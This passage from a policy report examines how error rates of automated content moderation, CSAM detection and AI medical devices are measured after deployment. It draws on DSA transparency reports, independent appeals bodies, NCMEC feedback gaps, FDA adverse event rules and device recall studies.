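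Google has had to correct its own figures on YouTube appeals. *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 the company changed its total to count only appeals against removals, excluding appeals against other actions such as age restrictions. Google also corrected figures for late 2019 that had wrongly listed some removed videos as reinstated.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

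The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions, first within the platform (Article 20) and then before an independent body (Article 21). It also requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation. According to the European Commission, these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of the platforms' automated systems. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the Commission announced the first reports to use a standard template, which cover the second half of 2025.

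Platforms calculate error rates differently. Meta uses an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reverses. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. In the worked example, the same calculation gives 1% when the true error rate is 10%. Meta acknowledges that some reversals don't correct errors and that some errors are never reversed, and it calls the figure "directionally approximate".

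Meta also published overturn rates for ordinary Facebook posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. They ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. All were higher than the overall rate of 4.1%. The overall figure covers both platforms and apparently more than posts, so it is probably lower because it includes many automated actions that people seldom challenge successfully, such as closing fake accounts. Facebook closed more than 105 million accounts automatically in the same six months.

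Low overturn rates in some languages don't necessarily mean that the tools make fewer mistakes in them. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Facebook and Instagram together had 2,961 moderators who spoke Spanish, three who spoke Estonian, two who spoke Latvian and one who spoke Maltese. The overturn rate was 20.6% in Spanish but 6.4% in Estonian. The tools may be more accurate in Estonian, or there may be too few people to notice when they are wrong.

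TikTok's stated error rate is lower than Meta's. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that, in the second half of 2025, 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU were "confirmed as correct", which implies 2.4% were wrong. Global Dating Insights says the confirmation came from "subsequent checks". The figure is a real estimate of accuracy if those checks covered a random sample. But if TikTok counted a decision as correct whenever nobody successfully challenged it, the figure has the same weakness as Meta's.

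There is some reason to doubt the stated error rate. According to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide in three months and reinstated 8.95 million, or 4.4%. That is nearly twice the stated error rate, even though platforms normally find only some of their mistakes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 4.4% is worldwide, covers only videos and includes removals by people.

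TikTok's reliance on automation is still growing. In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

### Internal appeals

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. The Commission rightly presents this as a success for users, but the number of wrong decisions that nobody appealed is unknown.

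The Danish study compared eight platforms in the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Complaints per month in the EU | Wholly or partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,513,000 | 46% |
| Instagram | 1,413,000 | 40% |
| Facebook | 1,082,000 | 30% |
| X | 105,000 | 6% |
| YouTube | 67,000 | 27% |
| Pinterest | 55,000 | 28% |
| LinkedIn | 25,000 | 69% |
| Snapchat | 21,000 | 12% |

The appeal figures don't show that X moderates more accurately than LinkedIn. Three out of four complaints to X never reached a decision, and X reversed its original decision in about a quarter of the rest. Instagram's median time for handling a complaint was 12 minutes, but the reports don't show whether a person or an algorithm did the second review. If the same kind of model makes both decisions, it may repeat its mistake, and the platform will then record the wrongful removal as correct.

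The figures also differ between analyses. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* uses the platforms' filings for the same six months and reports 7.0 million complaints to YouTube, with a reversal rate of 9.6%. The Danish figures imply about 400,000 complaints and a reversal rate of 27%. Some companies file separate figures for advertising and other parts of a service, so the two analyses may have counted different things.

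### Independent reviews

Only a tiny share of disputes are decided outside the platform. Kieran Maynard counts 7,770 out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025, compared with 45 million decided internal complaints, and finds that 85.5% of the out-of-court decisions went against the platform.

That percentage is a poor measure of how often platforms are wrong, because many of the rulings are probably defaults. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In 7,378 of them (72%), the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default, without seeing it. Platforms lost 88% of all cases, but 59% of the 2,907 in which the centre could examine the content.

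The 59% is also hard to generalise from, because users choose which decisions to challenge, and the platform affects which cases get a proper review by supplying the content or not. Content was missing most often for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got the content in fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review.

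These rulings cover both kinds of mistake. The centre overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave a post up, including 70% of those about alleged hate speech. Facebook was much less likely to reverse its own decisions to leave posts up. In the first half of 2025, people who had reported an ordinary post appealed 1.94 million times, and Facebook removed about 190,000 posts (10%) as a result. The cases that reach the centre are probably stronger, since many come from organisations that know the rules well.

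Out-of-court rulings are not binding, and the centre still doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms carry them out, though sometimes they do. In December 2025 a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required. The centre found in the photographer's favour, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. The centre had to decide whether Meta had followed its own policy, so it did not assess whether the photograph would have harmed anyone.

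### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove fewer posts, partly because it was making too many mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the company's estimate that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. Meta was removing millions of items a day at the time. The estimate excluded its actions against large spam attacks.

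Meta switched off some of the automated systems that made the most mistakes while it worked on them. It also raised the score at which others would remove a post, and sometimes required more than one review. It has since published these results:

| Period | Meta's estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals wrong | Excludes large spam attacks |
| First quarter of 2025 | Mistakes cut by half | United States |
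| Second quarter of 2025 | Mistakes cut by more than 75% since the changes began | United States |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of removals wrong on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | Worldwide |
| End of first half of 2026 | About 9% wrong on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | Worldwide |

The second-quarter figure is from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the third-quarter figure is from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and the latest is from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

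The worldwide figures are more informative than an overturn rate because they don't depend on appeals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples removed content and has people label whether each item broke its rules. Two people may label the same item, with a third settling any disagreement. Precision is also called positive predictive value.

The first estimate in the table, between 10% and 20%, may not be comparable with the later figure of about 9%, because the first estimate left out large spam attacks and the later ones may include them. Meta removes hundreds of millions of spam items from Facebook in a quarter. Suppose it removes 100 million pieces of spam, 5% of them wrongly, and 10 million posts for violence, 30% of them wrongly. The combined error rate is 7%, and a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell how much higher the rate was for violence. Meta's *False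 Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges this problem and explains that Meta estimates mistakes separately for different kinds of content before adding them up.

Meta made at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. That is more than half a million a day. In its own summary, Meta emphasised that these mistakes were less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures are accurate, but the percentage is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, most of which no one would have considered removing.

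Regular sampling also lets a company see sudden failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

### Whether appeals improve the models

Meta's DSA report describes a feedback loop in which human reviewers record which rule each removed post broke, and these labels help train Meta's classifiers. YouTube similarly said in 2019 that it expected its software to get better at detecting hate speech as staff removed more videos under a new policy.

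Meta instead describes using appeals to monitor a tool after launch. Before launching a new tool, Meta runs it silently and has people check what it would have done, much as some hospitals test a model before showing staff its output. After the launch, engineers track how many actions the tool takes, how many people appeal and how many appeals succeed. If something looks abnormal, they may have people label a sample of the tool's recent decisions, or they may shut it down. The report does not specify whether a successful appeal also becomes a training example.

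An alarm like this works well for detecting when a tool breaks, but it is less useful if the tool has been wrong 10% of the time since its first day, because appeals against its decisions will look normal.

In the worked example, if the platform trained its classifier directly on appeal results, successful appeals would correct 1,000 labels, but 9,000 harmless posts would stay in the training data as examples of rule-breaking. The corrections would mostly apply to posts by the kinds of people who appeal. If speakers of one language rarely appeal, the classifier could keep misclassifying posts in that language no matter how often it is updated. Labels from a random sample would avoid this problem, though a platform would need many of them to cover languages with few speakers.

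When matching software removes a post by mistake, one successful appeal can help many users. If a reviewer has wrongly added a news photograph to the list of forbidden images, the software will remove every copy it finds. Correcting that entry would protect everyone who posts the photograph later, and the company could use its logs to restore the earlier copies.

### Estimating what moderation missed

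Appeals by people whose posts were removed can't reveal harmful posts that stayed up. Platforms estimate exposure to these posts by measuring prevalence, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines as the percentage of views that are of violating content. A company can take a random sample of views and have reviewers label the post seen in each one. If 7 out of 10,000 sampled views were of posts that broke the nudity rule, the estimated prevalence of nudity is 0.07%.

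Sampling views gives more weight to posts that many people saw. A forbidden video with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view. This makes sense for measuring exposure, but it is little help in estimating how many forbidden posts exist.

Because violations are rare, samples have to be large. If a random sample of 10,000 views includes 7 violating ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.14%. Meta publishes much narrower ranges, such as 0.07% to 0.08% for nudity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. A simple random sample would need more than a million views to be that precise, although a company can use fewer by sampling more heavily where it expects violations.

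Prevalence is a useful check on Meta's decision to remove less. In the first quarter of 2025, when Meta halved its mistakes in the US, prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of content. But bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. An increase from 0.065% to 0.09% means people saw violent content almost 40% more often.

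Measured prevalence can also change because reviewers label posts differently. In late 2025 the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to better training and procedures for reviewers. If so, the earlier figure was too low, and users were not seeing more nudity. Changing the rules can also change measured prevalence, since posts that a company decides to allow no longer count as violations, however many people see them.

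Meta has also begun to use AI to measure prevalence, which should make larger samples affordable. But the measuring model may make the same mistakes as the moderating model, as can happen when AI models check one another's work in hospitals, so people would still need to label some of the sample.

### Measuring harm

Prevalence is a closer measure of harm than a reversal rate, because a post has to be seen to hurt anyone. But it weights all views equally, so a researcher's view of a post that encourages self-harm counts as much as a suicidal teenager's.

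Removing a post can also change the outcome, as treating a patient can. If no attack follows the removal of a threat, the removal may have prevented one, or the author may never have meant the threat.

For some kinds of content, a platform could run an experiment to test whether removal discourages further violations. Suppose its classifier normally removes insulting comments that score 95% or more. For a month, the platform could randomly leave up one in ten of the comments that only just reach this score, then compare the two groups of commenters. If 20% of those whose comments were removed broke the rules again within a month, compared with 25% of those whose comments stayed up, removal would seem to discourage insults. The platform should count violations in random samples of later comments rather than rely on its usual removals, because it may watch people more closely after they have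 broken a rule.

An easier method doesn't require deliberate exceptions to the removal rule. Comments that score 94.9% are nearly identical to those that score 95.1%, but the software removes only the second group. An analyst can compare what happens to the commenters, or to the conversations, just above and just below the cutoff. The result applies only to borderline comments and may not hold for the worst ones, which the platform most wants to remove.

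Experiments that leave harmful posts up are least acceptable where the possible harm is greatest. It is easy to defend leaving up a mild insult, but not a credible threat or instructions for suicide. The harms from these more serious posts are also rare and happen away from the platform. A company may have a complete record of a threatening post but no way to link it to a police report about an assault.

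Large policy changes are another source of evidence. The Danish study cites research by Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organisation, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. Researchers could look for changes in bullying or self-harm afterwards, but many other things changed in the same year. Even exposure to violent posts depends heavily on the news. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributed to world events. A staggered rollout by region, like those hospitals can use to test alerts, would allow a fairer comparison.

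## Child abuse reports whose results seldom return to platforms

American companies that learn of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police. Police can then find out things that reviewing the post again could not show, such as who the child is and whether the person who uploaded the picture is abusing a child, but they seldom tell the platform what they learn.

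A typical report goes through these stages:

1. A user uploads a picture. Software flags it and the platform removes it, sometimes after an employee has looked at it.
2. The platform sends NCMEC a report, ideally with the picture, the time of the upload and the internet address it came from.
3. NCMEC estimates where the user is and passes the report to police. In the US, these are federal agents or one of 61 regional task forces.
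4. An officer decides whether to pursue it. The officer may need a warrant to open the picture and a subpoena to get the user's name.
5. The officer can record the outcome in NCMEC's system, which then gives the platform general statistics about its closed reports.

Federal law requires platforms to report the child abuse they find, but not to look for it, and no law requires officers to record the outcome of a report.

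### Known pictures and new ones

Most platforms that search for CSAM start with matching software, which turns each uploaded picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known CSAM. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others also match resized or compressed copies but occasionally produce a false match. NCMEC's analysts review a picture at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. At the end of 2025, the list had more than 12.1 million hashes and 78 companies used it, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

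New pictures need a classifier, and its answers are harder to check. An employee can check a doubtful match by comparing the two pictures, but has nothing to compare a new picture with. It may be unclear whether the person in it is 17 or 22, or whether a photograph of a baby in the bath is innocent. Often the police have to find out who the person is and why someone took the picture before anyone can be sure. Developers of classifiers therefore need results from investigations much more than those who run matching software do.

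Matching can still produce mostly false positives. Amazon scans data from the public web for known CSAM before using them to train AI models, and in 2025 it reported 1,098,047 possible instances to NCMEC. People later reviewed them and confirmed 4,376. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley, who was investigating the quality of companies' reports, that the other 99.6% were false positives. The scans did not cover customers' accounts.

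Software that is seldom wrong about any one picture can still produce a figure like this. If Amazon had scanned a billion harmless pictures (its letter does not give the number), a false alarm on one in a thousand would have been enough. Police could not have discovered the problem, because the reports included no suspect or location to investigate. But a random check of 100 finds would probably have turned up no more than one real case.

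### What platforms hear back

The best evidence on police feedback comes from *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024). The Stanford team interviewed 66 people, including 15 current or former platform employees, 13 police officers and investigators (five of them outside the US) and eight NCMEC staff members. They also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters.

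Police could tell a platform what came of a report, such as an arrest, and whether the report was any good, but platforms rarely heard either. An investigator outside the US admitted, "We are poor at communicating back outcomes." One small platform had sent about five reports in recent years, after an employee checked each one, and had never received a reply. Its staff found this distressing, especially in one case where they thought the picture had appeared nowhere else.

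The claim that platforms rarely learn the results of their reports rests on interviewees' impressions rather than a count. Only about a quarter of the people the researchers approached agreed to talk, and their platforms all made at least some effort to find CSAM. Platforms that make less effort may hear even less.

Some companies look for substitutes for this feedback. One tracks whether police follow up a report with a legal demand for more data, which shows that an officer took an interest but not what the officer found. Another contacts police abroad about its most urgent reports. Not every employee wants feedback. One was too busy for it, and another thought that learning what happened to users might further invade those users' privacy.

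Errors can continue when platforms get no feedback. One platform had been automatically reporting many files that its AI tool had misclassified as CSAM. NCMEC wrote to the company about the errors, but so kindly that staff did not realize how serious the problem was. They investigated only when they learned that NCMEC was about to name the company publicly for sending reports that police could not use.

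Even complete arrest records would be a poor test of the software. Between 5% and 7.6% of reports to the regional task forces lead to an arrest, depending on the estimate. Police lack the time to investigate many of the others fully, so those are not all false alarms. Grossman and colleagues found that two reports can look nearly identical, each about one person uploading one picture, yet one investigation leads nowhere and the other uncovers a child being abused. Police can tell the two apart only by investigating both. Arrests are therefore selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the cases someone chose to examine. A model that ranked reports by their similarity to past arrests would partly reflect those choices.

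### Why the results get lost

The simplest reason is a shortage of staff. A single task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, and telling platforms how one case turned out leaves less time for the next. Some officers also resented requests for feedback because they believed platforms already knew what police needed and chose not to send it. Grossman and colleagues thought many smaller platforms were willing to improve but needed precise advice.

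The technology makes it hard to link reports to their outcomes. NCMEC offers police software for managing reports, but when the Stanford team visited in early 2024, only a handful of the American task forces used it as their main system. Officers who use another system presumably have to tell NCMEC separately what happened. Duplicate reports also make linking harder. Belgian police once received more than 500 reports about the same offender within five months, so a single arrest would have been the outcome of all of them.

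The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but generally not by private companies. But if officials direct a company's search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and throw out the evidence. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that NCMEC itself counts as a government body or agent. NCMEC therefore avoids giving platforms written advice on what to report, because defence lawyers could present it as an instruction.

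This explains the lack of written advice better than it explains the lack of feedback on outcomes. Telling a company that its report led to an arrest does not direct it to search for anything, and NCMEC told the Stanford team that it was comfortable passing on feedback from police as information. NCMEC also brings police and selected platforms together twice a year. But lawyers on all sides prefer to avoid anything close to directing a search.

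A 2021 appeals court ruling also slowed police down. It requires them to get a warrant before opening a file that nobody at the platform has viewed, though other appeals courts have been less strict when the file matches one that staff had viewed before. Of the usable reports with attachments sent to the task forces in 2023, 40% contained no file marked as viewed or publicly available. At that time, platforms had to keep the reported data for only 90 days, so it was often gone before an officer asked for more. xAI now keeps such data for 12 months, which it describes as consistent with the 2024 REPORT Act.

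### Changes since the Stanford study

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, down from 36.2 million in 2023. The number fell partly because platforms can now combine copies of the same picture into one report when many people share it out of outrage or as a joke. NCMEC says it referred more than 18.8 million reports to police in 2025 and marked more than 4.5 million as "informational", meaning they lacked detail or contained a picture already reported many times. The two figures add up to more than the total, perhaps because some reports went to several countries.

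NCMEC's annual report does not give the number of reports for which police returned a result. Senator Grassley's inquiry made public one figure based on such results. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises a letter in which NCMEC criticised eight companies. According to this summary, when police gave feedback on Snapchat reports, they judged over 80% of them impossible to act on.

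Snapchat made about 752,000 reports in 2025, but the summary omits how many received feedback. The 80% may cover only reports about adults approaching children or sending them obscene material, since it appears under complaints about that conduct. The figure is too high for Snapchat's reports as a whole if officers respond mostly when a report annoys them, and too low if they respond mostly after making an arrest.

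Snap (2026), Snapchat's owner, disputed the criticism. It said one task force had told it that perhaps one in five of Snap's reports were usable a few years ago, compared with one in two now. These figures are one task force's impression, reported by a company that benefits from them. But Snap also listed specific changes it made after talking to police and NCMEC, such as including more lines of a reported chat and evidence that an adult knew the child's age.

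Meta's account shows a more complete feedback loop. Its software sometimes concludes that a user who claims to be an adult is a child. Police said that Meta's reports did not explain why, so they could not persuade judges to authorise requests for records. In 2025 Meta rewrote the explanation, added users' profile descriptions and included at least 30 messages in every report based on text. Meta (2026) also says that in January 2026 it found a coding error at NCMEC that was sending low-priority reports straight to the task forces. Fixing the error, which retraining Meta's models would not have done, cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching them by around 45%.

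By August, NCMEC reported that all eight companies had significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon, for example, now has people check material it finds on the public web before reporting it. The committee credits its chairman's inquiry, although Snap had begun its changes in 2024 and Meta had made many of its own in 2025. Most of the improvements make reports more useful to police, but they do not require police to tell anyone what came of the reports.

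### What national police figures measure

Some national police forces have counted how many of the reports they receive are relevant. Belgium received about 15,000 in 2021, and 40% contained material that was illegal there, according to a source that Grossman and colleagues cite. Germany's federal police received about 205,000 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and considered roughly half relevant under German criminal law. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, confirmed CSAM in 852 (20%) and classed 471 (11%) as false positives.

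Critics of scanning sometimes treat every report that police did not find relevant as a mistake by the software. In Ireland that would give an error rate of 80%, when the police themselves counted 11% as false positives. An invented set of 100 reports shows how the two can differ:

| What police conclude | Reports | Was the software wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal and new to them | 40 | No |
| Illegal in the US but lawful locally | 20 | No |
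| Duplicate of an earlier report | 15 | No |
| Too little detail to judge | 15 | Unknown |
| An adult, or an innocent family picture | 10 | Yes |

Police find 40% of these reports relevant, but the software was wrong in between 10% and 25% of cases. This range is not a classifier's error rate, because many reports come from matching or users' complaints. The counts also leave out abuse that nobody reported, so they do not measure the software's sensitivity.

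Reports that are not errors can still waste police time, and platforms have a reason to send them. A company that fails to report a picture risks a fine if the person in it turns out to be 17, but it risks little by reporting a picture of a 22-year-old. One platform employee told the Stanford team, "No one blesses you and says you've done what you need to do."

The European Commission encountered these gaps when it reviewed voluntary scanning. EU privacy law would have prevented companies from scanning private messages for CSAM, so in 2021 the EU passed a temporary exception, which required companies and national governments to report on the results. In its review of December 2023, the Commission found that companies had measured errors in different ways and that governments' figures on victims and convictions were incomplete. It found that companies were sending large numbers of reports,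 some of which had helped police identify victims, but it could not say definitively whether these benefits justified the intrusion on everyone else's privacy. The Commission saw no sign that the exception was disproportionate, but this was a weak finding because such patchy data were unlikely to reveal a disproportionate intrusion.

### The father who photographed his son for a doctor

In one well-known case, a result from the police reached the platform but made no difference. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in August 2022. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom Hill called Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to look at before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

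Mark's phone had automatically copied the photographs to Google, whose software flagged them. The pictures were new, so identifying them required a classifier and a human reviewer rather than matching against known images. Two days later Google closed his account, and he lost his email, his contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number. He appealed and explained about the infection, but Google refused to restore the account.

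San Francisco police obtained the contents of the account with a warrant. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" and closed the case. He had tried to contact Mark, but Google had shut off Mark's phone number and email address. Mark learned of the investigation only in December, from a letter. He asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent, but by Mark's account, the investigator replied that Mark would have to talk to Google himself. Mark sent Google the police report and appealed again, without success.

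Google stood by its decision, saying its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. It said a later review of the account had also found another worrying item, a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video and could no longer view it, but he thought it sounded like an innocent family moment.

Google may set stricter rules than the criminal law, so a finding of no crime does not prove that the pictures complied with its policy. But Google's reviewers had only the files, while the investigator could also consider the rest of the account. A missing rash is also weak evidence against a father whose doctor had diagnosed an infection, and Google could have asked him for medical records.

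## Legal duties to watch results after deployment

The law that makes platforms report child abuse did not require the San Francisco police to tell Google what they had found about Mark. The rules for medical devices are stricter. US law has long required manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, and the EU's AI Act will require the makers of many AI systems to collect evidence of how they perform in use. Both regimes put most of the duty on the maker, although the hospital or bank that uses the system usually has the data on outcomes.

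### Who must report a device failure in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain its reporting rule in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, as well as any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if they need to act urgently to protect the public.

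Hospitals have narrower duties. A hospital must report to both the FDA and the manufacturer when a device may have caused a death, and to the manufacturer when it may have caused a serious injury, but it can choose whether to report a malfunction. Reporting is also optional for individual doctors, patients and carers, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. Hospitals and other healthcare facilities file only about 0.5% of the reports in the FDA's database for all devices, and voluntary reporters about 0.7%, according to figures in *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. Manufacturers file almost all the rest, and they often depend on a customer to tell them that something went wrong.

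The duty to report starts when someone becomes aware of an event. The reporting rule doesn't require anyone to search for events.

### Why a missed diagnosis may not count as a malfunction

An infusion pump that delivers ten times the right dose has obviously failed. It is harder to tell whether a sepsis model has failed when a patient it gave a low score develops sepsis the next day. The model may still have worked as designed, because a few low-risk patients do get sepsis. Staff may not think of the model at all, since it never showed them an alert.

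Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. Nobody can tell from that case whether the device is faulty. If it gives the same prediction for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly miscalibrated, but someone has to link all 100 predictions to their outcomes to find out. Detecting drift, or a model that works badly for one ethnic group, also requires linking many predictions to outcomes. The reporting system deals with one event at a time, so it is poorly suited to finding errors like these.

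Manufacturers sometimes report a missed diagnosis when a later test plainly contradicts the first. In 2019 a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis, then developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed the result was wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, although it traced the mistake to an analyst, not the software.

### Which clinical software falls outside the rules

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

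1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

For example, a program that lists cholesterol drugs suited to a patient's test results can qualify, but one that reads CT scans cannot. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance argued that it added conditions with no basis in the law. The FDA (2026) replaced that guidance in January. Under the new version, the agency also doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that offers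 a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would not regulate this program, but it would regulate a version that predicted trouble within 24 hours, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the reasoning. The distinction is sensible, but even a doctor with plenty of time can't tell from the reasoning whether patients with similar scores went on to have heart attacks. Finding out takes years of follow-up. Errors in long-range predictions take the longest to appear, and the exemption means that no one has a federal duty to report them as device failures.

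Under the guidance, software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm is a regulated device, but MedCity News (2026) reports that many sepsis tools have been used as general decision support without FDA review. It describes Bayesian Health's spring 2026 clearance as the first for an AI system that continuously monitors patients for sepsis. This implies that Epic's alert, on sale since 2018, had not been cleared.

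### What adverse event reports and recalls reveal

Babic and colleagues found 943 FDA reports for 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. A system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of them (63%). Babic and colleagues also say that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but their table doesn't support this, since the four largest product categories add up to 82%.

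A large number of reports doesn't show that a product is dangerous. Some users of the glucose monitor had made mistakes, such as using expired test strips, and its maker may simply have been diligent about reporting. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death, and both deaths were reported as unrelated to the device. The database also doesn't show how often people used each product, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports.

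Many reports lacked basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The missing locations are a particular problem for AI, because a model can work well at one hospital and badly at another. An investigator could not tell from these records whether ten reports of missed diagnoses came from one hospital or ten.

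Recalls are a second source of evidence. In a recall, the manufacturer often corrects the product, for example with a software update, rather than removing it. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%). Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. The 458-day figure leaves out devices whose faults had not yet been found, so the typical fault probably takes longer to find.

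Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source about 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled. The search relied on matching product names and may have missed some entries, but it suggests that public safety reports often give no warning of a recall. Manufacturers may have found these faults through their own tests or through complaints that they did not have to report.

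In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found a weaker link between missing validation and recalls, and their range of uncertainty included no link. If the link is real, manufacturers could have found some of these faults before launch.

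AI devices seem to have fewer adverse event reports and recalls than other devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had a reported adverse event. They may be safer, or their errors may be harder to notice. The 2026 review *From model failure to system harm* found no estimate of how often AI harms patients that accounted for the number of patients exposed.

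### Monitoring as a condition of sale

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The request imposed no new duties. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) says the agency wanted practical ways to detect drift, including changes in a device's inputs and outputs. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) adds that the agency saw systematic monitoring as increasingly relevant.

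For sepsis software, the agency had already gone further than the reporting rule by requiring manufacturers to look for errors before anyone complains. When the FDA (2024) authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, it set conditions for all devices of that type. The manufacturer must regularly assess how well the device performs in real use, look for the causes of any change, judge the effect on safety and tell users how it is currently performing.

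Under the conditions, the manufacturer chooses the method and timetable and doesn't have to publish the results. The conditions bind the manufacturer but not the hospitals that hold the patient records. If a hospital refuses to share the records, the manufacturer has to rely on its contract or find another hospital.

The clearance of Bayesian Health's sepsis alert shows how much the monitoring method matters. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) reproduces the company's summary of a test on 7,732 hospital visits. The device flagged 185 of 233 patients with sepsis (79.4%), short of the target the company had set in advance, but the FDA cleared it on the evidence as a whole. Of its 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct. A flag counted as correct if it came close enough to the onset of sepsis, apparently even if it came somewhat afterwards. The model's inputs also include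 medications and orders, so it may flag patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. If the company monitors the device in the same way, it could report steady performance without learning how often the device flags sepsis before doctors suspect it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include most AI that is itself a medical device and AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Four of its rules concern results after deployment:

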